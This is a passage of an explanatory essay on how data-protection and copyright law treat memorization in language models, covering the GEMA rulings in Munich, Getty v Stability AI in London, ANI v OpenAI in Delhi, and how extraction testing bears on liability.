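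| Some risk | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours where feasible | No |
| High risk | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours where feasible | Yes, with some exceptions |

Lawyers could argue over whether a model revealing a patient's details counts as a security failure, since nobody broke into anything. If the hospital treats the leak as a breach, it has to judge how severe the leak is to know which row applies, so a measure such as ENISA's breach formula is more useful than an extraction rate.

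The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also change these steps by requiring organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, within 96 hours. The middle row would disappear, and more would depend on whether the hospital rates a leak as "high risk" or just below.

### What would make a model a copy?

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, whereas the GDPR protects facts about Anna in any wording. A model that paraphrases a news report may therefore infringe no copyright, while a model that paraphrases Anna's doctor's note may leak as much personal data as if it had recited the note.

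Text is therefore the most important level for copyright. It is difficult to decide whether a model, which is a file of numbers, contains a copy of the books or songs it can reproduce. If it does, a developer who lets people download the model may be distributing illegal copies, even if no user ever asks for the text.

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, a model has memorized a specific item in its training data if someone can reconstruct an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that item from the model. The reconstruction can use any method, including ones that no ordinary user would try. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that such a model is a copy of the memorized work under US law.

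Cooper's later paper with the law professor Mark Lemley, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), is more cautious. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the help of a machine. The definition doesn't specify how reliably the machine must work, and a language model might produce a passage once in seven tries or once in a billion. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will look at what the model can do in practice, and will find a copy only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. US courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote, although more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, as the paper discloses.

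Their prediction turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, because someone has to decide what counts as straightforward. Evaluators can measure how easy extraction is by the number of tries, the prompt length or the money it takes. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in book extraction tests by Ahmed and colleagues, getting most of the first *Harry Potter* book out of Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44 and required no attempt to bypass its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced even more of the book, but only after 258 attempts to bypass its safeguards. A judge could decide that extraction is straightforward from Gemini but not from Claude.

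### Munich finds a copy

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics when given simple prompts. The court inferred that the model had memorized them, and held that both the memorized lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covered the memorization. The judgment was open to appeal.

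In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court undermined the exception by stretching "reproduction" to cover a side effect of training. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) likewise argues that encoding training data does not by itself make a model a copy in the legal sense.

In 2026, the same court ruled in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it again held that memorization in the model is reproduction, and compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. These formats also discard some of the original, but an MP3 is still considered a copy of the song. Rath reports in *Klage der Gema* (2026) that Suno has to pay damages.

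The comparison to an MP3 file works well for a song that the model outputs almost every time. It works less well for a passage that the model has only a small chance of outputting, because an MP3 file plays the same song whenever someone opens it. The court didn't need to say how unlikely a passage has to be before the comparison fails.

### London does not

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. During the trial, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claims about training and copied outputs, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because its weights reflect patterns learned from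 the images and don't store the images.

This reasoning doesn't cover a model from which someone can extract a particular photograph. A judge who asks only whether the weights store pixels will nearly always answer no, even for an image that the model reproduces perfectly. If the judge instead asks whether someone can extract the image, a developer could win over one photograph and lose over another. Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

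### Delhi finds the wrong evidence

The most detailed discussion of evidence comes from India. The news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court (2026) for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from using its articles, and gave nine examples of ChatGPT answers that it said copied them. The articles were all from August and September 2024, after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 (April 2022) and GPT-4o (April 2024), so neither model could have memorized them. The court concluded that ChatGPT had probably looked the articles up on ANI's website when users asked their questions.

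The Delhi High Court also compared ChatGPT's wording with ANI's. In one example, about an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, ChatGPT's answer to the first of two prompts gave the same facts as ANI's report but worded them differently and added commentary. Under an Indian precedent, the test is whether someone who has read both works gets an "unmistakable impression" that the later one is a copy. An edit distance can help a judge apply this test, but can't replace the judge's own assessment.

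In July 2026 the court refused the order. It held that storing the articles for training was reproduction but fell under an exception for fair dealing. These findings are provisional. The Indian law firm Intepat stresses in *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* that the court left memorization for the trial, so the ruling doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models have memorized some of ANI's work. ANI appealed, arguing among other things that the judge had stretched the exception too far for commercial uses (Jha, *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*). In September the appeal judges formally notified the other side (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*).

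A better test would have used articles published before the training cut-off, with newer articles as a control. If the model, without web access, had completed the older articles much more often than the newer ones, ANI would have had evidence of memorization.

Differences in the evidence help reconcile the Munich and Delhi rulings. GEMA had long, exact matches from ordinary prompts, while ANI had only loose matches to articles that the models had never trained on, even though, according to Intepat, it had used prompts designed to force copying. A court that applied Lemley and Cooper's test might well have ruled for GEMA and against ANI. The London and Munich courts also disagree about the law, because the London court asked what the weights store and the Munich court asked what the model outputs.

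Developers may also be liable for a model's outputs, whatever courts decide about the model itself. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though such opinions don't bind the court.

### Matching the measurement to the rule

Each of these rules needs a different measurement:

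| Legal question | What it depends on | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model anonymous? | Any level, if the leak concerns an identifiable person | Success against the most exposed people, with the attacker's cost and access |
| Whom must an organisation tell about a breach? | Severity | What leaked, how sensitive it is, whether it identifies people |
| Did the developer train on this work? | Membership | Training records, or a membership test with a very low false positive rate |
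| Does the model contain a copy? | Text, exact or nearly exact | Probability of extraction for that work, with the prompts and number of tries |
| Do the model's answers infringe? | Text that the product actually produces | Length and similarity of copied passages, and how often they appear in ordinary use |

The measures in the last two rows can give very different numbers for the same company. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. Rijo reports that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, and that the longest passages had 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts also ran more than 250 million prompts designed to extract articles, partly on models the public can't use. The outputs reproduced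 parts of just under 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average a little under 4.4% of each.

The first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of works, so they don't conflict. The conversation logs are better evidence of whether readers use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper, and the extraction attempts of what the model contains. Although the first rate is tiny, a billion conversations would still include about 1,200 copied passages.

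A result also applies only to the works tested. The Delhi High Court quoted a US ruling in several authors' case against Meta. Meta's expert couldn't get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books, and the authors' expert reached that length in only 60% of tests with the model most prone to copying. The US judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read those books. Another author couldn't rely on that finding or have it held against them.

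### Does honest testing create liability?

A graded report would help a court that has to set a threshold. Suppose a judge decides that a model contains a copy of a novel if a user can get a page of it within 100 tries. The judge could apply that test if the developer had published the probability of extracting each passage, but not if it had published only "pass" or "fail" against a limit of 1,000 tries. Another judge could use the same probabilities with a different limit.

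The same figures could also make the developer lose the case, because they give the author evidence of how much of a novel the model reproduces. In the US, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with $30,000 otherwise, and a report showing that the developer knew about the copying could help prove that the infringement was wilful. The GDPR has a similar problem, because its 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when an organisation becomes aware of the breach, and a hospital that never tests its model may never become aware of one.

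This worry is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against testing than it first appears. Authors can test a model themselves if its weights are public, and book extraction studies have also tested commercial products. Courts can make companies hand over evidence, which is how the publishers' experts got the 20 million conversations. Tests also help developers when the results are favourable. Meta's own expert evidence supported its defence, and OpenAI now cites the low rate in ChatGPT's logs in its own defence.

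The two areas of law also give developers different incentives to test for leakage. The EDPB puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a hospital that claims its model is anonymous without testing it is in a worse position than one that has documented a modest leak. Under copyright law, the author usually has to prove copying, so a developer can benefit from not testing. Publishing results is riskier than testing because it can give an author evidence of copying, which may push companies to run detailed tests and release only a reassuring summary. Google published memorization rates for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 4, though nothing in its report suggests that legal risk was the reason.

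Lawmakers could reduce the risk by, for example, stopping courts from treating a good-faith test as proof of wilful infringement if the developer acted on the result. The author could still sue over the copying itself, and a developer who found that its model reproduced a novel and released the model unchanged would get no protection.
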